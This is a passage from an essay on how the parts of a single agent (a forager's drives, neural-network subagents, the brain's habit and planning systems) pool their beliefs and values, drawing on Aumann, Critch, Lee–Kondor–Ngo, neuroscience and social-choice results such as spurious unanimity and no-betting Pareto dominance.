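For example, suppose both drives start with a 40% chance of a leopard. The food drive looks for tracks, which appear on 60% of mornings with a leopard and 10% without one. The safety drive listens for monkeys' alarm calls, which occur at the same rates and are independent of the tracks once we know whether there is a leopard. One morning there are calls but no tracks. The food drive's probability falls to 23% and the safety drive's rises to 80%. Once each learns the other's probability, it can work out what the other observed, because only missing tracks lead to 23% and only calls lead to 80%. Both then arrive at 64%.

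Aumann's proof supposes it is common knowledge that the food drive assigns an event probability p and the safety drive assigns it q. There is then a publicly known fact such that the food drive would assign p after any private observation consistent with it. Averaging over those observations, the event's probability given the public fact alone is also p. The same reasoning applied to the safety drive gives q for the same fact. With a shared prior there is only one probability given that fact, so p equals q, even if neither drive works out what the other saw.

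Drives seem to satisfy both premises of Aumann's theorem better than two people could, since they have the same past and can draw on the same memory. Critch's reply to Aumann, in his interview with Filan, was about people, who he thinks miss the premises by a wide margin. If the theorem needs a 1 on some scale of agreement, people reach 0.3, not 0.99. Their priors differ because their genes and cultures do, and even when they seem to know where they disagree, they may be using words differently. Two people arguing about privacy from AI systems might narrow their dispute to whether a lack of privacy will leave people distressed, without noticing that one of them counts a little sweating and a racing mind as distress and the other doesn't.

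The point about priors applies poorly to the drives of one agent, because they come from the same genes and upbringing. Evolution could still have given a safety drive a built-in expectation of predators that the food drive lacks. The point about words applies better, because if two parts of a brain represent the valley in different terms, each might receive the other's figure without being able to identify what it refers to.

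Critch's theorem also doesn't require full common knowledge. Critch notes that it is enough for the parties to have reached a "persistent disagreement" that the machine can't mediate. Nations may well have such a disagreement, but a forager that stores both drives' forecasts in one brain is much better placed to compare them and resolve it.

### Parts that learn separately

Two systems in one agent can share every observation and still make different predictions. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* (Woo, Costa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new coffee machine. You press a flashing button on the left of the screen and get coffee. A system that learns about objects will expect coffee from the flashing button next time, and a system that learns about actions will expect it from the left one. If the flashing button has moved to the right, the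 two systems make opposite predictions from the same observation.

Such systems might be able to reach agreement by communicating. Nayebi (2026) proves in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* that rational agents can reach approximate agreement even without a common prior. The agents repeatedly announce their current expectations, and each announcement narrows down the states of the world that the others consider possible. Eventually a single prior fits everyone's current beliefs, and the agents adopt it and continue much as in Aumann's setting.

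Finding a common prior can take many messages. For a fixed number of agents, Nayebi's upper bound on that number grows in proportion to the number of possible states, and a world with only 20 yes-or-no features has over a million states. For a broad class of procedures, the number needed in the worst case does grow this fast. Nayebi's analysis is about people and AI systems, but it suggests that parts of one mind with a narrow channel between them could disagree for a long time, and that their weights could shift a lot before they agreed.

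### Changing one's mind by thinking

Parts can also disagree because one has thought for longer. Suppose the forager's memory holds a record in which tracks are much more common two days after rain. The safety drive has worked this out and assigns tracks a probability of 90% on such mornings. The food drive has access to the same record but hasn't noticed the pattern, so it assigns 50%. If tracks appear on three such mornings, the food drive's weight falls from one half to about 15%.

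That night the food drive notices the pattern too. It has observed nothing new, but its forecasts now match the safety drive's. Critch's theorem doesn't determine whether its weight should stay at 15% or whether the forager should rescore the old mornings using the food drive's better reasoning, which would return the weight to one half. This is because the theorem assumes that each party's probability for every possible history is fixed before the first morning.

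Filan raised a similar case in the interview, suggesting that people can revise their priors when they learn a new way to reason, such as a rule of inference. Critch answered that someone who does this is changing which Bayesian agent they are, and is not acting as a Bayesian at that moment. By that account, the food drive that wakes up knowing the pattern is no longer the agent that made the agreement. Critch added that no physical agent is truly Bayesian, since that would take infinite computation. He said his framework neglects people and computers that change their beliefs "merely by thinking", and called this a major shortcoming.

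*Embedded Agency* (2019) finds the same gap in most theories of rational agency, which place the agent outside its environment and require it to be larger than that environment. But a drive is smaller than the forager, which is smaller than the valley. So limits on computation give drives a reason to hold different beliefs, but they also undermine the theorem we would use to work out what happens to the weights.

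### Subagents in a neural network

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) represent an agent's beliefs and goals with a single probability distribution over outcomes, such as the next word a language model will write. The agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome, so it favours outcomes it considers likely. A subagent gains from joining a larger agent if its expected utility is higher when outcomes follow the larger agent's distribution than when they follow its own.

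Lee, Kondor and Ngo compare two ways of combining subagents. *Linear pooling* averages their probabilities. *Logarithmic pooling* averages the logarithms of their probabilities, then converts the results back to probabilities that add up to 1. This is the geometric averaging that Dietrich derived for combining beliefs. They consider logarithmic pooling natural for neural networks because a network's final layer produces scores on a logarithmic scale, so adding up its components' scores amounts to logarithmic pooling.

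Suppose the forager's drives are subagents of this type. Both favour the near slope, but their second choices differ:

| Distribution | Valley | Slope | Home | Each drive's expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food drive alone | 19% | 80% | 1% | −0.54 (food drive) |
| Safety drive alone | 1% | 80% | 19% | −0.54 (safety drive) |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 10% | 80% | 10% | −0.81 |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 5% | 90% | 5% | −0.51 |

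Logarithmic pooling benefits both drives because it lowers the probability of any outcome that either considers very unlikely. This leaves more probability for the slope, which both favour.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that linear pooling cannot make one subagent better off without making another worse off. A subagent's gain equals the entropy of its own distribution, minus the entropy of the pool, minus the KL divergence between the two. The pool's entropy is at least the weighted average of the subagents' entropies, so the weighted average of their gains can't be positive. They compare linear pooling to a lottery that picks one subagent as dictator.

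This is consistent with the finding that Alice and Bob both gain from their bet. Their robot uses a linear mixture of their beliefs to forecast the colour of the cake, and then chooses the best action. The agents of Lee, Kondor and Ngo do not choose in a separate step, because the pooled distribution also describes their behaviour.

With only two outcomes, logarithmic pooling also fails. Suppose the food drive gives the valley a higher probability than the safety drive does. The pooled probability lies between theirs. The food drive gains from this decrease only if it gave the valley less than 50%, and the safety drive gains from this increase only if it gave the valley more than 50%. Both can't be true, because the food drive's probability is the higher one.

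With three outcomes, both drives can gain from merging, but they don't always. If two drives each give 80% probability to a different outcome and 10% to each of the other two, both lose under any positive weights. Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that a set of subagents of any size can be incompatible. They also show that an agent can gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses. They mention a desire to sleep, which might conflict with a group's aim of being productive even if the person as a whole shares that aim.

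The measure of welfare is a little odd. A drive that gives the slope 80% gets its highest score when the slope is certain, so it scores better by joining an agent that always goes there than by keeping control and following its own distribution. The mathematics also doesn't identify which subagents a network contains. Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be split, in many ways, into any number of distinct subagents.

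Their analysis covers a single step, so it does not show how evidence would move the weights, but it does suggest another reason for them to change. If developers give a helpful persona more weight while keeping the model's overall behaviour nearly the same, and no similar persona loses weight, an opposed persona must gain some to cancel the change. The paper offers this as an explanation of the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model to be helpful can make hostile behaviour easier to draw out. The limit on how far behaviour may change moves the weights here, even if neither persona gets better at predicting anything.

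### Parts that would refuse to merge

Richard Ngo, one of the paper's authors, has also objected to treating Pareto optimality as the standard for agents that merge. He argues that in practice the parts often can't build a fully consistent agent without concentrating power in a way that some of them would refuse. For example, a married couple sometimes have to decide separately without talking first, and their decisions may clash, so they are not Pareto optimal. One spouse could avoid the clashes by making every decision and counting the other's wishes fairly. But once that spouse had all the power, nothing would make them keep counting the other's wishes, so both may prefer to retain some control and accept the waste. Ngo thinks countries accept the inefficiency of democratic competition for the same reason.

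One reply is that parties who see a possible gain for both will find some way to get it. For example, Dai proposed in 2008 that two AI systems could build and check a third together. Ngo accepts that this could work if each system's code contains an explicit utility function. It doesn't help if the goals are encoded in a neural network that nobody can read, and a system could have adopted even an explicit function in order to bargain better.

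Drives in a brain are closer to the unreadable network. If fear could trigger flight regardless of what the rest of the forager had planned, the safety drive would have kept some power of its own. That power might protect it from a food drive that had come to dominate, but it could also interrupt trips that both drives would have approved in advance. The forager's behaviour would then not be Pareto optimal, so Critch's theorem would give no reason to expect its weights to follow the forecasts.

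### Habit and planning in the brain

Neuroscientists have good evidence that parts of one brain make separate predictions, and that control tends to pass to the part that predicts better. Most of this evidence concerns two learning systems. The habitual, or *model-free*, system learns from experience how much reward each action has brought. The planning, or *model-based*, system learns what each action leads to, then works out the best way to reach a goal.

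Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural Computations Underlying Arbitration between Model-Based and Model-free Learning*, studied how the brain divides control between these two kinds of learning. Caltech's *Pinpointing the Brain's Arbitrator* describes the task. People lay in a brain scanner and moved through rooms on a screen, choosing left or right at two stages and collecting the coins in the last room. In each round, the researchers told them which colours of coin they could exchange for money. The researchers also varied the chance that a choice would lead to a given room, which made planning harder or easier.

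The model that best fitted the choices and scans contained an arbitrator, which tracked each system's recent prediction errors and gave more control to the more reliable system. Two regions at the front of the brain, the inferior lateral prefrontal and frontopolar cortex, carried signals of both systems' reliability and of the comparison between them. The arbitrator seemed to work mainly by damping the habitual system when planning should take over.

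Later work found that control does not depend on reliability alone. Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty*, had 24 adults play a similar game with either two or four options at the second stage. People planned more when there were four options, unless the results of their choices were also highly unpredictable, in which case they relied on habit. An accurate forecaster can therefore lose control because consulting it takes too much effort. Critch's formula has no counterpart to this effect.

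Woo and colleagues tested the two systems of the coffee example in monkeys. In some blocks of trials one picture was rewarded more often, and in others one side of the screen was. The more consistently a monkey followed pictures, the less consistently it followed sides. The best model of the healthy monkeys' choices shifted the weights with each system's reliability and added a fixed bias for each animal, which acts much like bargained initial weights. Monkeys with damage to the amygdala did worse in both kinds of block, and Woo and colleagues conclude that this region helps arbitrate between the two systems.

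The two systems are not always fully separate. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) found that a signal in the ventral striatum, which they had expected to reflect only the habitual system's errors, reflected the predictions of both systems in about the same proportions as people's choices did. At least part of the brain therefore seems to use a combined forecast.

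*Value signals guide abstraction during learning* gives a formula for the weights that resembles Critch's. It treats the brain as a set of expert modules and lowers a module's weight exponentially as its recent average squared error rises. It differs mainly in letting old errors fade, whereas Critch's log-odds add up every past score. Suppose again that A and B always give "yes" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, and that 70% of the observations are "yes". Their average squared errors are 0.21 and 0.25. If the formula multiplies errors by ten, A's weight stays around 60% however long the two compete, so a brain that forgets in this way would never permanently silence B just for being a slightly worse forecaster. Under Critch's rule, A's weight would approach 100%.

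These experiments show trust shifting between systems in the brain, but they don't show that the brain gives a better forecaster's *goals* more weight, because the systems they compare pursue the same reward. In the game used by Kim and colleagues, silver, red and blue tokens all converted into US cents at rates shown before each trial, so the person still wanted the same money when control passed from habit to planning. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* assumes a shared goal, since its two systems "estimate the same value function" and differ only in the errors they make.

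*Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning* reports that people rely more on whichever is more reliable, their own experience or watching others, though some do this more than others. *Disorders of compulsivity* finds that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder or alcohol use disorder planned less than healthy people did in a task where planning worked best. That study measured which way of predicting rewards guided people's choices. It did not compare the weights of competing goals, so it does not show that addiction is one drive overpowering another.

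An experiment to test Critch's rule inside one animal would need two systems with different goals and different forecasts. It could make the food system better than the safety system at predicting something irrelevant to both goals, such as herons at the waterhole. If the weights on the goals follow the rule, the animal should then accept a greater risk of injury for the same amount of food. If the animal only comes to trust the food system's forecasts more, it should predict herons better but accept no more risk than before.

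## Whether the parties should accept moving weights

Parties agree to moving weights because each expects its own weight to rise on average. The weights always add up to 1, so at least one party is mistaken. Several economists and philosophers hold that such agreement does nothing to justify the plan.

### Agreement for contradictory reasons

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who may fight a duel at dawn. Each scores winning as 1, calling off the duel as 0, and losing, which is fatal, as −5. Each therefore wants to fight only if he puts his chance of winning above five sixths, about 83%. Each man is at least 85% sure that he will win, so both prefer to fight. Whoever wins, their utilities add up to −4, compared with 0 if they call off the duel.

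Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler argue that society should not cite the men's agreement to justify the duel, since they agree only because their opposite values and opposite beliefs cancel out. They don't argue that anyone should stop the duel.

This is a case of *spurious unanimity*. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) argues that such agreement has no authority. An observer who ranks one option above another needs a reason, and in Mongin's view a bare preference doesn't supply one, even if everybody shares it. People may prefer a bridge to be built, for example, without having considered how it will redirect trade. The observer therefore has to look at people's reasons, and in the duel these contradict each other. Mongin assumes that everyone is rational and can defend their preferences, so his argument doesn't depend on anyone reasoning badly.

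*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes voters who, like the parties to a merger, agree on a rule for later decisions. Some want to pass an amendment and others want to reject it, and each group believes that more than two thirds of voters are on its side. Both groups therefore support a two-thirds rule, which is bound to disappoint at least one of them.

The cake bet has the same structure. Suppose Alice and Bob shared a single probability of red:

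| Shared probability of red | Alice expects from the bet | Bob expects from the bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| 50% | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 90% | 27 | 3 | 30 |

Splitting the cake gives them 20 each, for a total of 40. The bet lowers that total by 10 whatever the colour, because the second half of a cake is worth less to its owner than the first half. Each of them likes the bet only because they expect the other to bear the loss.

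Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) prove in *A Case for Incomplete Markets* that if people with different beliefs divide goods and everyone gets something, a division that is Pareto optimal by their own beliefs is not Pareto optimal under any single set of probabilities. Whatever the true probabilities are, some other division would be better for everyone, though nobody may know which. The result doesn't carry over to every merger. For example, the forager's first-morning policy, to visit the valley only if there are no tracks, would also be best under equal weights if both drives put the chance of a leopard at 40%.

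Alice could reply that she isn't an outside observer and is free to act on her own beliefs. But suppose she finds that in earlier disputes where she and Bob were both 90% sure, each was right half the time. If they had bet on a cake each time, she would have averaged 15 per cake instead of 20. This record should make her less confident, and once her probability of red falls to two thirds, she no longer expects to gain from the bet.

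### A test that screens out bets

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a stricter standard for calling a change an improvement. Everyone the change affects must prefer it by their own beliefs, and there must also be at least one single set of probabilities under which they would all prefer it. These probabilities don't have to match anyone's actual beliefs, since all the parties may be wrong.

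One of their examples is a bet on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. One person puts the probability at two thirds and the other at one third, so each is glad to stake a dollar. The bet fails the test because no shared probability gives both of them an expected gain.

In another example, a computer scientist has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She gives it a 90% chance but can't afford the risk. An investor gives it only a 30% chance, but agrees to put up the million in return for half the profit. This deal passes because the investor gains on average if the chance of success is above one sixth, and the scientist gains at any chance above zero, so both gain on average whichever estimate is right.

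The cake bet fails when we compare it with an even split. Alice prefers the bet only if the probability of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if it is below one third. The forager's policy of checking for tracks can pass. Suppose the drives would otherwise toss a coin to choose between the valley and the slope:

| | Food drive | Safety drive |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss, by each drive's own prior | 7.0 | 8.25 |
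| Valley only if there are no tracks, by each drive's own prior | 7.7 | 8.6 |
| Coin toss, if both put the leopard at 40% | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| Valley only if there are no tracks, if both put the leopard at 40% | 7.4 | 9.2 |

Both of the forager's drives gain from checking the tracks, under their own priors and under the shared one, because the tracks help the forager avoid injuries. The colour of the cake gives the robot no information that either owner cares about. Moving weights can produce both kinds of policy, so the test has to be applied to each change separately.

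Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler also prove that we can check for a shared belief without knowing what anyone believes. For every way of averaging the affected parties' utilities, the change must raise the average in at least one state of the world. An equal average of Alice's and Bob's utilities is 15 under the bet and 20 under the split, whether the cake is red or green, so the bet fails. Misreported beliefs can't affect this part of the test.

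The verdict depends on what Alice and Bob would get without a deal. If they would get only 10 each, the bet passes the test, because both would prefer it to no deal under any shared probability of red between one third and two thirds. The test then supports the merger, though it would still favour replacing the bet with a split.

### Cooperation against fairness

Critch's practical argument for moving weights is that a deal is less likely to fail if it leaves no possible gain unused. The strength of this argument depends on what the parties would do otherwise.

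Suppose that Alice and Bob could each get 22 for sure without the robot. They would refuse to split the cake but agree to the bet, so the deal would go ahead only because of the bet. But under any single probability of red, the bet gives them a combined 30, compared with the 44 they would have had by staying apart.

Suppose instead that without a deal they would fight over the cake. Fighting would take 1 point from each of them, the winner would get the whole cake, and each is 75% sure of winning. Each expects 21.5 from fighting, so again they refuse the split and accept the bet. This time saving the deal with a bet is worthwhile, because the bet gives them 30 points in total and the fight would leave them with 28. The deal also passes the no-betting test, because if both thought the two colours equally likely and the two winners equally likely, each would expect 15 from the bet and 14 from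 the fight.

Nations that overrate their chances in an arms race resemble the second pair, but other people also have a stake in whether they sign a deal. Critch told Filan in a 2020 interview that he worries a failure to share AI systems could lead to wars or to damaging fights over technical standards. A deal that turns out badly for one nation might still be better for everyone else than a race.

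Even so, Critch called his theorem "simultaneously a negative result" because it reveals a conflict between cooperation and fairness. A party may join the agreement because of its false beliefs and then be penalised for holding them. When Filan asked how the work might do harm, Critch imagined someone simply running the formula. Everyone would be excited at the start because the plan would look great by their own beliefs, but some would end up much worse off. He thought designers should add fairness as a constraint, but said he did not know how to balance it against cooperation.

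Filan replied that stock markets also reward people who know more, and that these markets seem to work. Critch, who used to work in finance, pointed to the Occupy Wall Street protests and said that markets give a great deal of resources to whoever predicts them best. Filan answered that people who know little can buy an index fund, which holds a share of the whole market.

Moving weights offer something similar when there are at least three parties. Suppose A, B and C start with equal weights. A and B always give "yes" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, and C always forecasts the weighted average of their forecasts. C's first forecast for "yes" is 0.6, the same as the merged agent's. After a "yes", A's weight rises to 0.389 and B's falls to 0.278, but C's stays at one third, as it would after a "no". C can't lose or gain weight this way, but it has to let the agent serve it using beliefs taken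 from the other parties. In a merger of two, the same strategy would mean adopting the other party's beliefs.

### Trusting a forecaster without serving it more

A merged agent can use evidence to decide whose forecasts to trust without changing its priorities. To do this, it needs a *belief weight* for each party, which measures how much it trusts that party's forecasts, and a *value weight*, which measures how much it serves that party's goals. The agent averages the parties' priors using the belief weights, updates the result by Bayes' rule, and maximises a sum of utilities with fixed value weights. Updating the averaged prior changes the belief weights by the same formula that changes all the weights under Critch's rule.

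An agent that starts with equal belief weights on A and B gives "yes" a probability of 0.6. If 21 of the first 30 observations are "yes", A's belief weight rises to 92% and the agent's next forecast is about 0.68. After 100 observations in the same proportion, the forecast is almost exactly 0.7. If the agent divides a harvest between A and B, and both have logarithmic utility, each still gets half. Under Critch's rule, B would get 8% after 30 observations and almost nothing after 100.

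The forager would start with a 40% probability of a leopard and then revise it. With equal value weights, it would always accept up to a 20% risk of injury, whereas moving weights would eventually shift that limit either to 60% or to below 3%.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proved a theorem supporting this design. They apply the Pareto condition only to choices between options whose chances all the parties agree on. By Harsanyi's theorem, the merged agent must then maximise a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. Its prior must also be a weighted average of their priors. To see why, suppose every party gives some event a probability of one half. Each is then indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. The merged agent must be indifferent too, so it gives the event a probability of one half. The rest of the proof extends this to other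 probabilities.

This theorem deals with one set of beliefs at a time, so, as Dietrich points out, it would allow the value weights to jump whenever beliefs change. His theorem rules this out. It requires a group to respect unanimity only when its members share all their beliefs, to update by Bayes' rule, and to respond continuously to changes in its members' preferences. The value weights can then depend on the members' values but not on their beliefs, so evidence can't move them. Critch reaches the opposite conclusion because he also requires the merged agent to respect agreements between parties whose beliefs conflict. Whether the weights should move therefore depends largely on whether the merged agent should respect such agreements.

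Dietrich's rule combines beliefs by geometric averaging with fixed shares, so evidence doesn't change how much weight each party's beliefs get either. With equal shares, A's and B's combined forecast would stay at about 60% even if A kept doing better. Dietrich rejects ordinary averaging because the result depends on whether the group averages or updates first. In his version of the duel, where both men learn that the second does not have a superior weapon, whether the group favours fighting depends on the order. But the order is a problem only for a group that averages its members' current beliefs each time. A merged agent that remembers the original priors can keep updating their average.

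In *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, Pivato and Tchouante (2024) argue that weighing people's values is an ethical problem and deciding what to believe is an epistemic one, and that a single theorem need not settle both. They apply the Pareto condition only to gambles on events whose probabilities almost everyone agrees on, such as the spin of a roulette wheel or a late digit in a precise measurement. This is enough to prove that the merged agent maximises a weighted sum of utilities, but it doesn't restrict the agent's beliefs. The parties could therefore fix the value weights first and then choose whichever forecasting method works best, even one that neither of them had proposed.

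The drawback is that the agent will sometimes overrule a unanimous choice, as it would by splitting the cake. A more flexible way of making decisions is unlikely to fix this. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves that a group that follows every unanimous preference can still end up ignoring some of its members, even if the group's preferences take a much more general form than expected utility.

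A party also has to accept decisions based on estimates it rejects. After a first morning without tracks, the safety drive puts the risk of injury in the valley at about 25%, above the forager's limit. The forager's pooled estimate is about 11%, so the forager goes to the valley. This gives the safety drive a reason to exaggerate the danger, although it would lose belief weight later if its inflated forecasts proved inaccurate.

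### When beliefs are vague

Real parties may not have exact probabilities. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, parties again have ranges of priors, and a party accepts that one option is at least as good as another only if this holds for every prior in its range. For example, two politicians each think an event has a chance of between 20% and 80%. A reform would give the first politician 30 if the event happens and −70 if it doesn't, and would give the second −70 if it happens and 30 if it doesn't. The status quo gives both 0.

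Neither politician accepts that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because each can name a plausible probability at which the reform would benefit him. But no single probability works for both, and the reform leaves them 40 worse off in total whatever happens. So agreement can be spurious even between parties with identical ranges of belief. The paper proves that a group that respects every shared refusal of this kind can give weight only to members who share one exact prior, or to a single member. A companion paper, *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), applies a similar requirement to lotteries with known chances, where beliefs can't conflict, and obtains usable rules.

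The paper on robust decisions also shows that the merged agent can maximise a sum with fixed value weights if it has to respect shared refusals only where the parties' values agree. For every way of picking one plausible prior from each party, the agent's range of beliefs must then include some average of those priors.

Suppose the food drive considers any chance of a leopard from 5% to 20% plausible, and the safety drive any chance from 50% to 80%. The forager can use a single figure of 40%, which lies between any chance in the first range and any in the second. If the ranges were 10% to 60% and 30% to 80%, no single figure would work. Chances of 10% and 30% from the food and safety drives respectively would require a figure of at most 30%, while chances of 60% and 80% would require at least 60%. The forager would have to keep a range of its own and might be unable to tell whether the valley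 is better than the slope. It could settle such cases by judging each option by its worst plausible result, but that would usually keep it on the slope, which favours the safety drive even though the value weights are equal.

### Sharing information first

Critch said in the interview that we mostly leave people's preferences as they are, but that people can improve each other's beliefs by sharing what they know. He wanted the institutions that govern powerful AI systems to exchange information so that they start on equal terms, perhaps with a small reward for those that knew more. If the exchange leads the parties to the same beliefs, the weights stop moving without any special rule.

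Pooling beliefs is not a substitute for sharing information. Mongin and Pivato call the problem "complementary ignorance", and *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) illustrates it with a horse race. In a version with three horses, one party has learned that the first horse can't win, and the other has learned that the second can't, so each gives the third horse a 50% chance. Under the condition that Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler impose, the merged agent must also give it 50%, because both parties agree on that figure. But if the parties shared what they had learned, they would know that the third horse was certain to win.

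Geometric averaging gets this case right because it gives zero probability to any horse that either party rules out. The same feature is dangerous if a party is certain of something false. If the food drive were sure that there was no leopard, a forager using geometric averaging could never come to believe there was one, however many tracks it saw. With ordinary averaging, the tracks would reduce the food drive's belief weight, and the forager could learn that there was a leopard.

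Sharing information can be difficult or against a party's interests. A party with a valuable secret, like Alice after a secret look at the cake, may do better by keeping it. Critch could imagine a future in which people have a right to informed trade, but agreed that providing the information would take a lot of work. Filan added that some knowledge is hard to share, such as what a guest has learned over a lifetime about how they come across in conversation. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* notes that people may also disagree for reasons other than having different information. The weights would still move because of any disagreement that remained after sharing.

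### Floors and limits on bets

The parties could keep moving weights but agree that neither's weight will fall below a floor of, say, 20%. In the harvest example, A and B would then each get at least a fifth of the crop. But each is certain that it would get nearly the whole crop without the floor. Each therefore expects to give up about a fifth of the crop for protection that only the other will need, so both would vote to remove the floor. A party that has doubts can protect itself by including them in its prior, like the learner that gave its rival's model a 10% chance.

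The floor also needs a rule for recovery. Suppose the agent keeps the full record and raises B's weight to 20% whenever it would otherwise be lower. If 700 of the first thousand observations were "yes", it would take about 160 "no" observations in a row to lift B's weight above the floor. If the agent instead forgets any losses beyond the floor, as it did when B was free to leave, B recovers quickly if the world changes, but A loses credit for much of its accurate forecasting.

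When options are all-or-nothing, a floor may have no effect on the bet or prevent it completely. In the cake example, a floor below one third leaves the bet unchanged, while any higher floor makes the robot always split the cake.

The parties could also make every bet smaller. If each observation moved the log-odds by half the usual amount, A's weight after 30 typical observations would be 77% instead of 92%. This would slow B's decline but not stop it, since A's weight would still reach 98% after 100 observations.

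Blume and colleagues found the same difference between two restrictions on financial markets. A tax on trades slows people's losses, while a borrowing limit caps them. They simulated two people whose incomes move in opposite directions, so each has good reason to insure with the other. In one case, one person correctly believed the two possible states were equally likely, and the other gave the first state a 55% probability. Unrestricted betting hurt the mistaken person as much as a permanent 6% cut in consumption would. Halfway through, that person would have blamed the losses on bad luck and still expected to prosper.

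They then let each person's belief be anywhere from 45% to 55% and looked for the worst result for the worse-off person. As a share of what that person would have if both were right, it was equivalent to:

| Market | Worst-off person's steady consumption |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted betting | 93.5% |
| Borrowing limit of two years' average income | 96.0% |
| Tax on trades, with a loose borrowing limit | 96.2% |
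| Ordinary saving and borrowing only | 99.5% |

This way of scoring favours restrictions because it considers only the worst case. If everyone's beliefs were within one percentage point of the truth, unrestricted markets would do better than ordinary saving and borrowing. No restriction helps both people for every possible true probability. Blume and colleagues give the example of two people with logarithmic utility who put an event at 60% and 40%. If the true probability is between about 45% and 55%, both do better with an even split than with a bet. Outside that range, the more accurate person gains from the bet.

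In these markets, people use the same contracts to bet and to insure, so limits on betting can also restrict insurance. The best borrowing limit in the simulations was 36% of a year's average income, just above the 33% that people with correct beliefs would borrow to smooth their incomes. A merged agent with fixed value weights doesn't face this trade-off. With equal weights, it would give each of the two people half of their combined income in both states, which insures them fully without any bets.
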